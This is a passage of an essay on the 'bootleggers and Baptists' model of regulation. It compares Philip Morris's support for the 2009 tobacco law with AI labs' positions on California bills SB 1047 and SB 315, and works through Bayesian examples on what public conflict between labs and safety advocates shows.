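The law also required FDA approval for new tobacco products but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. It banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of the market. Many people thought the exception was made to win Philip Morris's support, according to the Congressional Research Service. Philip Morris did not get everything, however. The law prohibited terms such as "light", which the company had defended, and no longer protected the taste of cigarettes.

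None of this made the health groups friendlier. In June 2009 the Senate passed the bill 79 to 17. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Senate Casts Historic Vote to Regulate Tobacco Products* (2009) celebrated the vote, accused tobacco companies of marketing deadly products to children, and did not mention that the biggest of them had supported the bill. Three weeks before the vote, an appeals court had upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had broken federal racketeering law. In November 2026 the Campaign was still asking Congress to investigate the industry's influence.

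Some health researchers thought the campaigners had given away too much. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks argued that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. They also feared that the company would use the phrase "FDA regulated" to restore its image. In their view, campaigners had made this mistake before. A 1965 law put health warnings on cigarette packets, but in return it blocked states and cities for more than forty years from restricting cigarette advertising.

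They acknowledged that the new law had strengths, including large picture warnings and an end to that block on local advertising rules. So a bill can benefit a bootlegger and still contain much of what the Baptists asked for.

### Where AI resembles tobacco and where it does not

Philip Morris and health groups wanted the same tobacco law in 2009, despite decades of hostility. An alliance in this weak sense doesn't require friendship, so OpenAI's subpoenas don't show that OpenAI and Encode will never want the same law.

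The table compares the tobacco law with the first large AI safety bill and with the one that brought OpenAI and the advocates together.

| | Tobacco law, 2009 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies for | Philip Morris | xAI's owner; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Companies against | R. J. Reynolds, Lorillard | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No frontier lab known; a trade association fought the audits |
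| Campaigners | Leading health groups for; some researchers critical | Safety groups for | Safety groups for |
| How a supporter might gain on rivals | Advertising limits and easier treatment of existing products | Fewer free models to compete with | No obvious way; audits apply only to large developers |

SB 315 resembles the tobacco law most. OpenAI supported it less than a year after demanding its critics' private messages, much as Philip Morris backed a bill while the bill's other supporters were calling the company a menace to children. OpenAI had also changed sides, since it had fought SB 1047. A lab that wants customers and governments to trust it has some of the same reasons Philip Morris had to look responsible. The labs also want a federal law that overrides state laws, as the 1965 tobacco law did. That precedent is a good reason for safety groups to be wary of trading state powers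 for a federal rule that may turn out to be weak.

In tobacco, the market leader wanted the law and its smaller rivals fought it. Most of the leading AI labs, however, fought SB 1047, which exempted nearly all the small firms it would supposedly hurt.

The AI bills also lack the features that helped Philip Morris. Advertising limits make it harder for customers to discover other brands, but a published safety plan or an annual audit doesn't stop customers from switching labs. R Street itself reports that the technological lead in AI has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, so a law had no equivalent of Philip Morris to protect. The closest parallel would be the limits on progress that several labs called for in late 2026, which could preserve the labs' ranking much as advertising limits preserve market shares.

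There is also much less evidence about the labs' motives, because nobody has an archive of their lobbying comparable to Philip Morris's internal papers. Without those papers, historians would know that the company supported regulation but not that it was pleased when its rivals objected.

### How much should one fight count?

Some invented numbers help to show how much the conflict should change anyone's mind. Suppose a lab would publicly oppose a major safety bill with probability 0.3 if it were allied with the advocates, and 0.8 if it were not. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely then learns that the lab has opposed the bill. The new probability of an alliance is

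(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27.

One fight therefore takes the probability from 50 to about 27 percent. That is a substantial change, but far from a refutation.

Three fights would be much stronger evidence against an alliance than one if they were independent. Each would multiply the odds of an alliance by 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, so three would turn even odds into a probability of about 5 percent. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sent the subpoenas, and its president helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores. All three could follow from one fact, such as an unusually combative management, so someone who already knew about SB 1047 should not have been very surprised by the others.

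Suppose that after the first fight, each of the next two had a 60 percent chance of happening if there was an alliance and a 90 percent chance if there wasn't. After all three fights, the probability of an alliance would then be about 14 percent. The evidence about labs in general is even weaker, because we can learn little about Google from three fights with OpenAI.

The fights should also be stronger evidence about the strong claim than about the weak one. A subpoena, for example, should be about as likely whether the weak claim is true or false, so it should hardly change our estimate of that claim. Its likelihood should depend much more on whether the strong claim is true.

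Anyone who cites OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as proof that there is no alliance must also count its support for SB 315 as evidence for one. On the original numbers, the probability that a lab does not oppose a bill is 0.7 with an alliance and 0.2 without one. Someone whose estimated probability of an alliance had dropped to 27 percent after OpenAI fought SB 1047 should therefore have raised it to about 57 percent when OpenAI supported SB 315.

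The critics face a similar constraint. If they say that allies often fight over early drafts, they raise the probability that an ally would oppose a bill, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.7. A lab's opposition to SB 1047 then lowers the probability of an alliance only from 50 to 47 percent. But an ally now has only a 0.3 chance of not opposing a bill, so a lab that stays out of the way of SB 315 raises the probability of an alliance only to 60 percent, when it would otherwise have reached 78.

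### What would refute the alliance claim?

Some versions of the claim fit anything a lab does. On these versions, a lab that supports a bill is a bootlegger, and a lab that opposes it is bargaining. If the lab takes no position, its trade association is acting on its behalf, and if it sues the advocates, the partners never had to be friends. The two probabilities in the example are then equal whatever happens, so no event can be evidence for or against the claim.

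The commenter on Econlib suspected that the whole model has this weakness. The commenter asked how bootleggers contribute to a ban, whether with campaign money, with fake grassroots groups, or by mobilising their friends and relatives. Without an answer, the commenter thought, the model does little to explain why a law passed, and serves mainly as an argument to Baptists about who really benefits from their campaign. That is too harsh on the model in general, since Horpedahl found the liquor stores' money in Arkansas, and McDaniel and Malone found Philip Morris's memos. But the complaint is fair about many people who apply the model to AI, because they point to a possible benefit without showing any such contribution.

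Critics can make the weak claim testable by predicting, before a vote, that a particular lab will support the final text because of a specific clause that protects it from competitors. If the lab opposes the bill with that clause still in it, the critics were wrong about that bill, and if this keeps happening, they were also wrong about the pattern.

Disclosure of the advocacy groups' donors would do much to settle the strong claim, since it would either reveal lab money or rule out the simplest version of that claim.

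Internal documents would be the best evidence on both claims. A memo showing that OpenAI's lobbyists secretly hoped SB 1047 would pass would seriously weaken the argument from conflict, and one showing that they had planned from the start to stop any binding state law would weaken the critics' case just as much.

But documents can leave room for suspicion too. McDaniel and Malone had very few documents from after 2002 and could not say why Philip Morris had accepted the stricter bill of 2004. They suspected the company backed it because it knew the bill would fail. Philip Morris went on to support a similar bill until it became law, which makes that explanation seem less likely.

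People who cite public conflict as evidence against an alliance should also say what would change their minds. Astral Codex Ten complained that none of SB 1047's opponents admitted their mistake when the big labs opposed the bill. By the same standard, anyone who took that opposition as proof that the labs and the advocates were enemies should have reconsidered, at least about OpenAI, when the company endorsed the audits in Illinois.
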